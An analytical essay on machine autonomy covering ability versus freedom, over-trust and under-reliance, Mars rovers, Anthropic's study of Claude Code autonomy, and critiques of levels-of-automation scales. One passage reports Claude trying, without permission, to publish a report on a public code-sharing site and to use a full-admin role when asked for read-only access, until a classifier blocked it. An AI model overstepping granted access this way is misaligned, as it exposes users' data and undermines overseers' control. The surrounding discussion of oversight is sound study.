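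Two identical copies of an agent can differ in freedom, so nobody can discover how free an agent is by examining the model. Hsu and colleagues therefore describe the deployment rather than the product, because an agent confined to a test environment with read-only access poses a different risk from the same agent with access to live systems. Granted freedom is still a fact about the agent, just as having a driver's license is a fact about the driver, even though an authority issued it and can revoke it. Self-sufficiency is also a relation, between a machine and a task in a situation, while granted freedom is a relation between the machine and the people who have authority over it.

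The objection is also wrong about actual freedom, which depends in part on what the machine does. If a rule forbids an action and some safeguard makes it impossible, the machine's own tendencies don't matter. Hsu and colleagues recommend this kind of safeguard for the platforms on which banks build agents, so that actions outside the permitted set are unavailable in software and not merely against policy. But many rules have no such safeguard, so the outcome depends on whether the machine complies. Luck and colleagues similarly wrote that designers can guide an autonomous agent only through the motivations they build into it.

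Anthropic reports some cases from its own offices. When an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead. When asked to set up read-only access to billing data, it tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account. Nobody had given it permission to do either, and the classifier stopped both attempts. Without the classifier, the agent would in practice have been free to do both, while a more cautious agent under the same settings would have stopped to ask.

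## When ability and freedom do not match

In 2013, Bradshaw and colleagues charted machine autonomy on a plane, with self-sufficiency (a machine's ability) on the horizontal axis and self-directedness (its freedom) on the vertical. They divided the plane into four regions and labeled each with the problem designers tend to face there.

| | Low self-sufficiency | High self-sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
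| **High self-directedness** | Over-trust | Not well understood |
| **Low self-directedness** | Burden | Under-reliance |

A robot lawnmower could fall into any of the four cases. If it moves only when its owner steers it by remote control, it is low on both dimensions, and the owner has the burden of directing it. If the owner lets it roam a garden with a pond it cannot detect, its freedom exceeds its ability, which is over-trust. If it detects ponds reliably but the owner still steers it by remote control, its ability exceeds its freedom, which is under-reliance. If it mows the whole garden alone at hours it chooses, its ability and freedom match, but the owner may not know whether it has finished or why it has stopped.

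Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012) published an earlier version of the plane in *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, with the last region labeled "opaque". They use "opacity" to mean that team members cannot stay sufficiently aware of each other's state and actions. Besides lacking information, they add, people may find a machine hard to predict or redirect. Several experiments have examined whether opacity makes teams perform worse.

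Over-trust and under-reliance are mistakes that people can correct by changing how much they let the machine do. Burden and opacity are drawbacks that can remain even when freedom matches ability exactly. The regions also overlap more than the drawing shows. Under-reliance brings burden with it, because an owner who follows a competent mower around the garden works as hard as the owner of an incompetent one. A machine that is high on both dimensions need not be hard to understand. An elevator runs all day without supervision, and its passengers can see which floor it has reached.

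### Moving up the diagonal

Designers usually want to reduce burden by making a machine self-sufficient enough that people can trust it to direct itself. Bradshaw and colleagues therefore describe the designer's main challenge as moving up a 45-degree diagonal on the plane, so that ability and freedom increase together. Moving straight up would give the machine freedom it is not ready for, and moving straight to the right would add abilities that nobody lets it use.

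The angle is only figurative, because neither axis has units. The advice amounts to raising ability and freedom together, without specifying how much ability justifies how much freedom. That depends on how much harm a failure would do. A mower that misses a strip of grass one time in ten does little harm, but the same failure rate would be unacceptable in a machine that gives injections. Bradshaw and colleagues note that people commonly limit a machine's self-directedness if errors could be disastrous. But the plane has no axis for the harm a failure would do, so two machines at the same point on it may need different treatment.

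Johnson and colleagues used the diagonal to plan an experiment in which a person and a software agent collected colored blocks in a simulation. They programmed the agent to make no mistakes, which ruled out over-trust. As they gave it larger tasks to do alone, they also took away the detailed commands, so players could not under-use it by steering every step. They could then measure how well the team did along the path from burden to opacity.

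### The Mars rovers

Bradshaw and colleagues define under-reliance as human practice or policy preventing a machine from performing actions it is competent enough to perform in the current situation. Their example is the early Mars rovers, whose abilities NASA left partly unused for fear of an expensive failure.

Accounts by engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs NASA's Mars rovers, partly support this. NASA landed two rovers, Spirit and Opportunity, in 2004, and together they drove more than 10 kilometers in their first 21 months. In *The Mars Exploration Rover Surface Mobility Flight Software*, Biesiadecki and Maimone (2006) explain that operators could command the rovers directly or hand over several aspects of driving to them. The rovers could also select targets of interest themselves, though this mode remained "largely underused". In *Tradeoffs Between Directed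 and Autonomous Driving on the Mars Exploration Rovers*, Biesiadecki (2007) describes how the team chose between planning a drive on Earth and letting the rover adapt as it went.

The title of the 2007 paper suggests that NASA was weighing tradeoffs more than distrusting the machine. Some of NASA's caution matched real limits in the rovers' ability. According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead* (2025), earlier rovers could get around unexpected obstacles to some degree, but not if the obstacles were close together. They also drove more slowly near sand pits, rocks and ledges because they could not react as far in advance.

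Caution could also have been right even when the machine was capable. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rover has 500 working days left and that letting it drive itself on a particular trip would save one of them. If driving itself could end the mission, the day saved is worth the risk only when the chance of that is below 1 in 500. A rover that survived 99.5 percent of such trips would be competent by most standards, but its operators would still be right to steer it themselves. Under Bradshaw and colleagues' definition, this would be under-reliance, but it would not be a mistake. Under-reliance is better defined as giving a machine less freedom than its ability *warrants*, taking into account the consequences of failure.

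Rovers now do most of their own driving. Their AutoNav software photographs the ground, builds a three-dimensional map of the hazards and plots a course. Gough (2026) reports in *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone* that Spirit and Opportunity used a first version for about 5 percent of their total distance, while Perseverance, which landed in 2021, has used its version for about 90 percent. On October 11, 2026, Perseverance broke Opportunity's record for distance driven on another world, having covered 45.22 kilometers in five and a half years. Opportunity took almost 15 years to drive 45.16 kilometers. Gough notes that the comparison is unfair to Opportunity because it ran on solar power, while Perseverance has a plutonium power source.

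The 90 percent figure measures how much of the distance software evaluated. The share on which Perseverance chose its own path may be somewhat smaller, because software can also evaluate the ground along a route that people have drawn. Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars*, state that the team used AutoNav to *evaluate* 88 percent of the 17.7 kilometers that the rover drove in its first Martian year. An engineering paper that IFLScience quotes similarly refers to software that evaluated the terrain on about 90 percent of the first 32.1 kilometers.

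The Mars rovers gained both ability and freedom, but ability came first. Perseverance's software looks up to 15 meters ahead and checks each wheel separately against the terrain, so it can cross rocky ground that would have stopped earlier rovers. It also has more freedom to choose how to reach a place that people have picked, but JPL engineers still plan each day's activities and mark areas that the rover must stay inside or keep out of. In December 2025, the team tried handing over part of the route planning too, using a generative AI system to plan the routes for two demonstration drives (NASA, 2026).

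### Counting the mismatches

A single point on the plane can hide how much a robot's abilities and permissions overlap. Suppose there are 14 possible actions for somebody in a care home. A robot there can perform nine of them alone, and the staff permit it to perform ten, but only six are in both sets.

| | Can do alone | Cannot do alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Permitted** | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| **Not permitted** | 3 | 1 | 4 |
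| **Total** | 9 | 5 | 14 |

The robot can ride the elevator, deliver mail and collect laundry, but nobody has given it permission, so these three actions show under-reliance. The staff allow it to pour tea, clear a cluttered table, push the meal cart through a heavy fire door and carry a long bench, but it cannot manage these four actions alone, so they show over-trust. The remaining action, giving injections, is neither permitted nor within its ability.

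The 2004 chapter on adjustable autonomy defines *available* actions as those that are both possible and permitted, and *achievable* actions as the available ones that the robot can also accomplish. The robot has ten available actions and can achieve six of them alone. If a nurse holds the fire door and takes the other end of the bench, two more become jointly achievable, for a total of eight. The tea and cluttered-table tasks remain available but not achievable, even with help.

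The robot's absolute capability is the range of actions it can perform, here nine. Its absolute freedom is the range of actions it may perform or leave undone, here ten, provided that nobody obliges it to do any of them. Its absolute autonomy depends on both and here consists of the six actions that fall within both ranges.

The robot is capable of 64 percent of the 14 possible actions and free to take 71 percent. That puts it almost on the diagonal, where ability and freedom are supposed to balance, yet for seven of the actions it has one without the other. Another robot with the same totals could have both for as many as nine actions or as few as five. A designer who follows the advice about the diagonal should therefore compare ability and freedom action by action.

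The count also gives equal weight to every case of over-trust, but the dangerous permissions are those for actions that a machine can attempt but not complete safely. If the robot is allowed to open the fire door but can't, it stops in front of the door and the only harm is a late meal. Permission to pour tea is worse because the robot can start pouring and get it wrong.

### Four ways to adjust

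According to the 2004 chapter, adjusting a machine's autonomy can mean changing its permissions, its obligations, its capabilities, or what is possible in the situation. Each change would affect the care-home robot differently.

Changing permissions takes the least work. The staff could permit the elevator, the mail and the laundry, and withdraw permission for tea and table-clearing. Without any change to its hardware or software, the robot would then have 11 permitted actions, nine of which it could do alone and two with help.

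The staff could also change the robot's obligations. They could require it to call a nurse before it takes the cart to the fire door, so that the two share a task the robot would fail at alone. Or they could waive some of its hourly rounds if these leave it no time for the mail.

Which actions are possible depends on the situation. If the home stocks a refrigerator with cold drinks, delivering them becomes a fifteenth possible action. If somebody locks the kitchen at night, no one can pour tea there, so the robot's permission to pour it is not a hazard until morning. The last option is to improve the robot. A better gripper might let it pour tea and clear tables safely, which would raise the number of actions it can perform from nine to eleven and the overlap from six to eight.

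A manager who knows only that the robot does six jobs can't tell whether it needs a new gripper or more permission. A new gripper wouldn't help it deliver the mail, which it could already do if it were allowed to. More permission would make its tea-making more dangerous.

### Are the dimensions independent?

Neither ability nor freedom determines the other, and all four cells of the care-home table are filled. But a change in one often causes a change in the other, which drawing them at right angles can obscure. In the 2004 chapter's example, adding obligations usually reduces a machine's capability.

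Obligations usually reduce what a machine can do, because its capability includes its resources. A robot that must report its position every ten seconds uses battery power and computing time that it could have spent on other work. A car's speed and fuel level are related similarly, since either can be high while the other is low, but driving fast uses up the fuel. Some obligations instead preserve ability. A robot that must return to its charger at 20 percent power can do more over a week than one that is allowed to run its battery flat.

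A new obligation tends to move a machine down and to the left on the plane, because it reduces the machine's freedom and uses up its resources. Waiving an obligation tends to move the machine up and to the right, the direction Bradshaw and colleagues recommend, and requires no engineering. Whether waiving it is wise depends on what the obligation was for.

People tend to grant freedom to machines that have done well, but freedom also affects what people can learn about a machine's ability. If operators never let a machine attempt a task alone, they collect no evidence that it would succeed, so under-reliance can go unnoticed and persist. Over-trust is easier to notice, at least where failures are visible.

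### How much freedom people give a coding agent

Claude Code is a large source of data on how freedom changes with use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) covers millions of interactions with the company's models. It uses "autonomy" informally to mean how far an agent operates independently of human direction and oversight, which is close to self-directedness.

Anthropic measured how long the agent works in one turn, from when it starts until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The growth was in the very longest turns. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes at the start of October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

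People with more experience of the tool also supervised it differently. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5 percent of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9 percent among more experienced users. Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each action beforehand, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The agent's freedom therefore rose in one respect and fell in another, since experienced users more often skipped approval beforehand but also interrupted more.

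These comparisons are between groups of users, and the groups differ in more than experience. The data cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, about five months before publication. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged at least five a day, and such people probably differed from ordinary users from the start. Anthropic itself mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings at the time required manual approval, so some of the change may just reflect people finding the setting they preferred. (Auto mode has since become the default on many plans.)

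The most ambitious conclusion is that a "deployment overhang" exists, meaning that models could handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. This amounts to claiming that people generally rely too little on coding agents. The Decoder notes that OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, make similar arguments. All three companies profit when customers hand more work to AI, so the evidence should be examined closely.

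If autonomy depended only on what models can do, turns should have become longer in jumps, whenever Anthropic released a better model. They lengthened smoothly, which reasonably suggests that something else also contributed, such as growing trust, more ambitious tasks or improvements to the product. But when freedom grows faster than ability, users may be correcting earlier under-reliance or starting to trust the model too much, and the curve would look the same in either case. Distinguishing the two requires knowing how the longer turns ended.

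Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. These figures are better evidence because they show freedom and results improving together, which counts against a slide into over-trust at Anthropic. They are weaker as evidence of unused ability, because better models would produce the same pattern even if no ability had gone unused, and Claude judged whether each task succeeded.

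Anthropic also compares its turn lengths with METR's time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. The longest turns in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes by the measure used for this comparison. The two figures measure different things, because a time horizon is counted in human working time and 42 minutes is how long the agent ran. If an agent worked ten times as fast as a person, to take an invented ratio, it would finish a five-hour task in half an hour, and users who let it run for 42 minutes would already be letting it do more work than METR's estimate covers. Anthropic acknowledges the difference and rightly says in a footnote that it does not attempt to reason across the two metrics. Yet it concludes in the main text that the two "together" suggest that people give models less latitude than the models can handle, which doesn't follow from the comparison.

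Turn length is also a poor measure of freedom because a lack of ability can end a turn. Anthropic found that when Claude Code stops itself, it does so 35 percent of the time to offer the user a choice between approaches, 11 percent to get approval or confirmation, and 12 percent to request missing credentials or access it needs to continue. When users interrupted Claude Code, they did so 32 percent of the time to supply missing technical context or corrections. A short turn may therefore mean that the user withheld freedom, that the agent needed help, or that the job was small.

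The longest turns have also become somewhat shorter since mid-January 2026. Anthropic suggests this is because the number of users doubled by mid-February, which changed the mix of sessions, and because people returned from the holidays to more tightly defined work. If hobby projects over the holidays kept these turns long, they presumably also explain part of the earlier rise in length.

The study shows that people gave this agent more freedom as they used it, and that they kept watching it. Some under-reliance is likely, particularly among new users who approved every step of simple work, but the data don't show how large it was. As with the rovers, a large gap between ability and freedom would not always be a mistake. Anthropic had Claude score individual actions by its business customers' agents from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Automated checks on whether a system was running scored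 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk, though looking up a record is not technically difficult. If these cases are typical, people set an agent's freedom partly by how much harm a mistake could do, so some unused ability is sensible.

### A measure that takes in both dimensions

The running time of an agent mixes ability and freedom in a way that nobody can undo afterward. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, define a measure that keeps more of the two apart. They call it TCR@k, for "task completion rate", and it is the share of a set of tasks that an agent completes with at most *k* human interventions per task:

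TCR@k = (tasks completed with *k* or fewer interventions) ÷ (all tasks)

An intervention here is a person's approval of an action. A security policy determines which actions the agent may take alone and which need a person's consent, and the researchers count the actions that need consent in each completed task. They assume that a person would consent to every such action in a task that ended well, rather than recruiting people to give the approvals. At *k* = 0, the measure is the share of tasks that the agent completes with no human involvement. With no limit on *k*, it is the share that the agent can complete if a person approves every action that needs consent.

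Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two agents each attempt ten tasks. Agent A completes eight, which needed 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 5 approvals. Agent B completes five and never needs approval.

| Approvals allowed per task | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 30% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| Agent B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Agent A is more able, as the right-hand column shows, but B does more when nobody is available to help. Which is better depends on how much human attention the user can spare. Kolluri and colleagues also define the total number of approvals over all completed tasks, which is 12 for A and 0 for B. This total reflects the burden on people, but a user who looked only at it would pick B and lose three tasks in ten.

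The difference between an agent's first and last columns is the share of tasks it is able to complete but not free to complete alone. For A this is 50 percentage points. If the policy is stricter than necessary, this gap puts A in the under-reliance corner of the plane. If the policy is right, the gap is a necessary result of keeping the agent safe. Kolluri and colleagues point out that earlier work had compared agents under strict security rules at *k* = 0 with unprotected agents that in effect had unlimited approvals. This comparison makes restricted agents seem less able, although part of the difference comes from their having less freedom.

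The measure is better at detecting under-reliance than over-trust. If the policy permitted every action, no task would need approval, and Agent A would score 80 percent in every column without having changed. Scores are therefore comparable only when the policy and the tasks stay fixed. The researchers also count interventions only under benign conditions, in which nobody is trying to manipulate the agent, so a lax policy would not lower an agent's score.

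Approval is also only one kind of help. It gives permission, whereas the nurse who holds the fire door gives the robot an ability it lacks, and a task that needs the second kind of help counts as a failure however large *k* is. Counting both kinds would bring the measure closer to the care-home table, where two actions became achievable because somebody helped. It would also make the count harder to interpret, since clicking "approve" and spending an afternoon repairing the agent's work would each count as one intervention.

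## The case against a single scale of autonomy

The IHMC group offers its two dimensions to replace single scales of autonomy. The best-known single scale has ten levels. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published it in 2000 as a short version of a 1978 table. The right-hand column below applies each level to an invented program that books hotel rooms.

| Level | Who does what | The hotel program |
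|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person decides and does everything | The traveler phones the hotels |
| 2 | The computer offers every alternative | It lists all 400 hotels with a free room |
| 3 | It narrows the alternatives to a few | It shows three hotels |
| 4 | It suggests one | It shows one hotel |
| 5 | It carries out the suggestion if the person approves | It books when the traveler clicks "yes" |
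| 6 | It gives the person limited time for a veto, then acts | It books in ten minutes unless the traveler objects |
| 7 | It acts and always informs the person afterward | It books and sends a confirmation |
| 8 | It acts and informs the person only if asked | It books and confirms only on request |
| 9 | It acts and informs the person only if it so decides | It books and may or may not confirm |
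| 10 | It decides everything and ignores the person | It books and never responds to the traveler |

Between levels 1 and 5, the computer takes over more and more of the work of finding, choosing and booking a hotel. From level 5 upward the work stays the same, so a program that can book a room at level 5 needs no new skill to do it at level 10. These levels differ only in how much say the traveler has and how much she is told afterward. On the IHMC plane, the scale runs right along the bottom edge and then up the right-hand side.

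Each level of the scale describes who does what but not how well they do it, so the scale doesn't separately identify over-trust. A program that often books rooms in the wrong city and one that never makes a mistake are both at level 7 if they book first and tell the user afterward.

### What the short list lost

In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people could remotely control underwater vehicles, especially their mechanical arms. No fully autonomous robot could do such demanding work at the time. Levels of automation were a way to get some of the benefits of autonomy without full autonomy.

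According to Johnson and colleagues, the original table filled three pages. One column described each arrangement, and two more listed what the human did and what the computer did. The entries used a small set of basic functions, such as requesting options, getting them, selecting an action, approving it, starting it and telling the other party about it. Arrows between the columns showed which function led to which. In the hotel example at level 5, arrows would run from the program's selection to the traveler's approval, and from there to the booking. The ten-line list keeps the computer's side and reduces the person's side to a few words.

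Later researchers also applied the levels to everything that whole teams of people and machines do, although the list's original title limited the levels to "a single elemental decisive step". Choosing one hotel is roughly one such step, but a business trip involves dozens. Software might book the trains at level 7 and suggest hotels at level 4 while the traveler applies for her visa at level 1, so no single level describes the trip. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

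Some of the IHMC criticism therefore applies to the condensed list and how people used it, as Johnson and colleagues partly acknowledge when they call their target the "simplified concept" of levels. The argument from two dimensions is more fundamental, because restoring the columns and arrows would not answer it.

### The argument from two quantities

Bradshaw and colleagues think that once readers accept that autonomy has more than one dimension, the case against a single scale should hardly need stating. Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

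1. A scale of levels ranks machines by one ordered quantity, and each level has more of it than the level below.
2. Autonomy consists of two quantities, self-sufficiency and self-directedness.
3. One machine can have more self-sufficiency than another and less self-directedness.
4. Therefore, no single number can rank machines by autonomy.

Whether the conclusion follows depends on what "rank by autonomy" means. It follows if one machine ranks at least as high as another exactly when it has at least as much of both ability and freedom. Suppose robot A scores 8 for ability and 2 for freedom, and robot B scores 3 and 6. Neither has at least as much of both, so neither should rank at least as high as the other. But a single scale gives each robot one number, and one of any two numbers is always at least as large as the other, so the scale will wrongly rank one robot at least as high as the other.

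A and B can still be ranked by a weighted average, but the order depends on the weights someone chooses. If ability and freedom count equally, A averages 5 and B averages 4.5. If freedom counts twice as much as ability, A averages 4 and B averages 5. Schools average marks in mathematics and French in this way, although they are different subjects. The average can be useful for awarding a prize, but a teacher can't tell from it which subject a pupil needs help with.

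The rovers and the care-home robot support the third premise well. The first premise is easier to doubt. Sheridan and Verplank could have meant level 6 to name an arrangement rather than an amount, much as a bus number names a route. The premise is still true of anyone who reads level 8 as "more autonomous" than level 6. Authors who reprint the short list encourage this reading when they label its ends "low" and "high".

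Johnson and colleagues use level 6 to show what follows from this reading. They added the reporting functions from level 8 so that one row would contain all the basic functions. A footnote to the 1978 table had allowed for such variations. In the altered row, the person requests options and the computer gets them, the person requests a selection and the computer makes it, and the person approves and the computer acts. The person may then ask what happened, and the computer reports. Solid arrows mark the steps that others depend on, and a dashed arrow marks the optional request for a report.

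This computer scores six out of ten on the scale, which makes it semiautonomous, but Johnson and colleagues call it fully autonomous in self-sufficiency and not autonomous at all in self-directedness.

"Not at all" goes too far, since the computer chooses the means. The row is also ambiguous about the person's part. Its description has the computer informing the person "in plenty of time to stop it", which suggests that the computer goes ahead if the person is silent, but the diagram makes it wait for approval. If the person falls asleep, the computer carries on only if it doesn't need approval. Johnson and colleagues notice that the description calls for a stop function, which the row lacks. The example works even without the extremes, because on either reading the machine has much more of one quantity than of the other.

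### Order, context and guidance

Most of the other IHMC objections would apply even if autonomy had only one dimension. The most damaging is that the levels are not always in order. Suppose a traveler at level 3 sees three of the 400 hotels and has no other way to find the rest, while a traveler at level 5 sees one suggestion but has the full list open in a second window. The scale ranks level 5 higher, yet the level 3 program has ruled out 397 hotels without anyone checking, and it may have more influence over which hotel its user chooses. Johnson and colleagues therefore ask who holds the power when one party filters the options the other sees.

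The upper levels have a similar problem. A level 9 program that happens to report every booking keeps its user better informed than a level 8 program whose user forgets to ask. Level 1 clearly involves less automation than level 10, but the order is unreliable for neighboring levels, which designers usually have to choose between.

The levels also assume fixed roles. In the 1978 table only the human makes requests and only the computer reports, so the human starts everything and has an implied duty to monitor what follows. That suited an operator and a mechanical arm. But the table has no entry for a request from the computer, such as when Claude Code stops to ask its user for a missing password. The rows also read as a sequence of steps, though in most teamwork the parties act at the same time. For example, a person who can stop a computer in time must be watching while it works.

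A level labels an arrangement but gives designers no reason to choose it. Johnson and colleagues complain that designers can only build one version, try it, build another and compare. They propose adding two columns to each row, one for what the person needs from the computer and one for what the computer needs from the person. Before approving a hotel, for instance, the traveler needs to know why the program chose it and roughly how confident the program is. The program needs to know her preferences and budget.

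Suppose a designer now wants the program to go straight from finding hotels to selecting one, without waiting for a request. On the ten-level scale this looks like progress, but the extra columns show that the traveler could no longer direct the selection or see the list. They don't show whether the time saved is worth these losses, so the designer may still have to build both versions. Johnson and colleagues worked through their case on paper and did not test whether designers who use the columns build better machines.

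Bradshaw and colleagues add that levels are not "human-centered" and neglect the ways that teammates support each other. These objections are weaker, because leaving something out of a scale is a fault only if somebody uses the scale to draw conclusions that depend on it.

### The Defense Science Board

According to the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, the 2012 report that prompted the essay on seven myths, military planners had used levels of autonomy for more than the levels could measure. The report described how the armed services, and even groups within one service, had spent significant time and money defining autonomy. Some planners had turned the levels into roadmaps in which each new vehicle was supposed to reach a higher level than the last. The report recommended that the Pentagon "abandon the debate over definitions of levels of autonomy".

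The task force's main argument against a single scale was that a vehicle doesn't operate at one level for a whole mission. Many functions run at once, and the operator and the computer may share the work differently in each. An unmanned aircraft can follow its route by itself while a person studies the pictures it sends. The task force also argued that roadmaps drew attention to the computer and away from its cooperation with the operator. This led to brittle designs that worked in expected conditions but failed in others, and the services had to add people to fill the gaps.

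The task force proposed looking at each design from three angles instead: which people in the chain of command rely on it, how the work changes from one phase of a mission to the next, and what the design gives up to get its benefits. The Predator, an unmanned aircraft, involved a tradeoff that no assigned level of autonomy would have shown. It collected so much more data that the military needed 30 percent more analysts, yet only 5 percent of the data reached soldiers on foot.

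Bradshaw and colleagues quote the Defense Science Board's report at length to argue against levels of autonomy. The report supports that argument, but not their view that autonomy has two dimensions. The Board calls autonomy "a continuum" that runs from complete human control of all decisions to the delegation of many functions under high-level supervision, which is still a single dimension. It objected to discrete levels and to giving one level to a whole vehicle. The task force based its advice on briefings, site visits and earlier studies, and did not compare projects that used levels with similar projects that did not.

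### The 2018 debate

Human factors researchers took up the question in a 2018 special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. The issue opened with an article by David Kaber of North Carolina State University on the assumptions behind types and levels of automation, according to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*. Kaber acknowledged that experiments on the levels had given inconsistent results and that research should move closer to real workplaces. But he called the levels handy, thought designers had nothing better, and wanted researchers to refine them.

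Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens had already moved partly away from a single scale in their 2000 paper, which divided automation into four functions (acquiring information, analyzing it, deciding and acting) and gave each its own level. The hotel program might gather prices at level 10, because it never consults anyone about that, but choose hotels at level 4. The paper made the ten-level list famous, but it described a machine by four numbers, so the criticism that researchers treat autonomy as one-dimensional is fairer when aimed at people who borrowed the list than at the paper itself.

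Johnson and colleagues reply that the four functions only confirm that functions differ and still leave out interdependence. For the argument from two quantities, it matters more that the four numbers describe how people and computers divide the work without separating what the computer is able to do from what it is allowed to do. A program might be limited to level 4 in choosing hotels because it chooses badly or because the traveler's employer insists on a human decision, and you can't tell which from four numbers any more than from one.

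Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends the approach with a model of the "degree of automation", in which more automation brings drawbacks as well as benefits. Wickens argues that simplifying the model in some places and elaborating it in others can meet some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design. A degree of automation again ranks the combinations of function and level in a single order, so it resembles an average of grades in mathematics and French. Such an average can be useful if it predicts something that people care about. A defender of the model could therefore accept everything the IHMC group says about the meaning of autonomy and still find the model useful for its predictions.

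Mica Endsley's *Situation awareness and the future of automation* uses five levels, from fully manual to full autonomy, but treats the level as one design choice, alongside what to automate and when. Designers set the level separately for each function, such as guidance or targeting, and it can change during the work as needed. This avoids the mistake that the Defense Science Board criticized, because nobody has to assign a level to the whole vehicle, though it still doesn't separate what a machine can do from what it is permitted to do.

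Jamieson and Skraaning, who study the control rooms of nuclear plants, replied to Kaber in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. They ask whether the level of automation can be used to predict how people will perform, and find little evidence that it can in complex work. Only four of the 18 experiments in the main review of the evidence had participants other than students, and the results of those four were inconsistent.

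They also report that some practitioners have not found levels useful. According to a 2013 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, several airlines began with policies that defined levels of automation as a simple hierarchy. With experience, they concluded that the hierarchy did not exist and let pilots use whatever combination suited the situation. A pilot can switch on the autopilot, which steers, and leave off the autothrottle, which controls engine power, or do the opposite. Neither combination is a higher level than the other, just as neither robot A nor robot B is more autonomous. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a software architect from the drilling company Schlumberger asked whether anyone present found levels useful, and nobody did.

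Silence at one workshop is weak evidence, but the airlines' experience is stronger because it includes a reason that matches the IHMC argument. In defense of levels, Kaber pointed out that SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, had adopted them for driving automation. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that SAE kept its scale simple partly by leaving out systems such as automatic emergency braking, even though they affect a car's speed.

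Jamieson and Skraaning also reject Kaber's point that designers have nothing better than levels, because the lack of a replacement doesn't improve a bad model's predictions. They are right about prediction, but designers also use levels as shorthand when they describe a product to each other, which doesn't require accurate predictions. Jamieson and Skraaning agree only partly with the IHMC group. They warn that making teamwork the only guiding idea would narrow designers' options much as levels have done.

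### Does the argument prove too much?

The IHMC group's argument could also undermine its own axes. Nobody can rank a thermostat against a robot vacuum cleaner by self-sufficiency, or Claude Code's manual mode against its auto mode by self-directedness. If pairs like these rule out a single scale of autonomy, they also rule out a single scale of self-sufficiency. The plane would then have no horizontal axis, and so no diagonal.

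The objection that levels of autonomy ignore context is no reason to prefer two dimensions to one, because it applies equally to any position assigned without naming the task, whether on one scale or two. Once the task and situation are fixed, machines can be ranked on both dimensions. Robots that fetch a soda from the same kitchen can be ranked by how often they succeed without help. A machine's freedom to take a particular action can be ranked by whether the action is forbidden, allowed with approval, or allowed without it. A single scale can be limited in the same way, and Sheridan and Verplank had already limited their table to a single step.

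The argument from two quantities still holds when each step is rated separately. In the care home, the robot can ride the elevator but isn't allowed to, so a nurse rides with the mail instead, and that step is at level 1. The step would also be at level 1 if the robot couldn't find the elevator button. The level is the same in both cases, although the manager would need to change a rule in the first and bring in an engineer in the second.

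Describing machines only by tasks small enough for them to manage does not make ability irrelevant. A critic could use this grain-size argument to claim that ability never varies, which would leave freedom as the only dimension. But whether a robot can deliver the residents' mail remains an open question however the work is divided.

The same argument supports more than two dimensions. Self-sufficiency could be divided into skill, knowledge and energy, and self-directedness into freedom from interference, choice of means and choice of goals, and machines can differ on each of these separately. Bradshaw and colleagues allow for this when they recommend describing machines by "at least" the two dimensions, and Johnson and colleagues write of multiple dimensions specific to each task. Using two is therefore a practical choice. It suits someone deciding whether to improve a machine or trust it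 more, because those are different jobs, often done by different people.

For some other decisions, one scale is enough. A traveler deciding whether she can switch off her phone needs to know whether the hotel program will wait for her approval before booking, not how good it is at its work or what else it may do. The ten levels separate a program that waits (level 5) from one that doesn't (level 6), and a point on the plane does not show this difference.

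## Other ways to divide up machine autonomy

*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) treats the control a user keeps as a separate dimension. For a traveler, this could mean whether the hotel program waits for her approval. Other researchers have divided autonomy by whom a machine is independent of, how often it succeeds, or what part its user plays. Each approach distinguishes things that self-sufficiency and self-directedness group together, though some newer scales for AI agents combine those two dimensions again.

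### Human control and computer automation

Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, objects to the ten-level scale because it implies that people lose some control whenever automation increases. He plots human control and computer automation on separate axes, and argues that a good design can be high on both.

Cycling and playing the piano involve much human control and little automation, because people want to master them. Airbags and pacemakers involve much automation and little human control, because nobody has time to intervene. Clocks, mousetraps and land mines are low on both. An elevator is high on both, because passengers choose a floor and follow their progress on a display, while software coordinates the cars and firefighters can override the software.

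Bradshaw and colleagues label the region of the IHMC plane where a very able machine is under close human control "under-reliance", so Shneiderman's ideal looks like a mistake by their account. The home thermostat suggests that this disagreement is only about wording. Bradshaw and colleagues call it self-directed at its small task, while Shneiderman lists it among the devices that give people good control. Both descriptions are right, because the thermostat runs without interference and the resident can still see whether the room has reached the temperature she chose, and can choose a different one.

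Shneiderman mostly uses "human control" to mean that people choose the goal, can see what the machine is doing and can stop it. People under-rely on a machine when they don't let it choose how to reach the goal, or keep interfering, even though it is capable enough to be given more freedom. Passengers can choose an elevator's floor without under-relying on it, but requiring an attendant to brake it by hand at every floor would be under-reliance.

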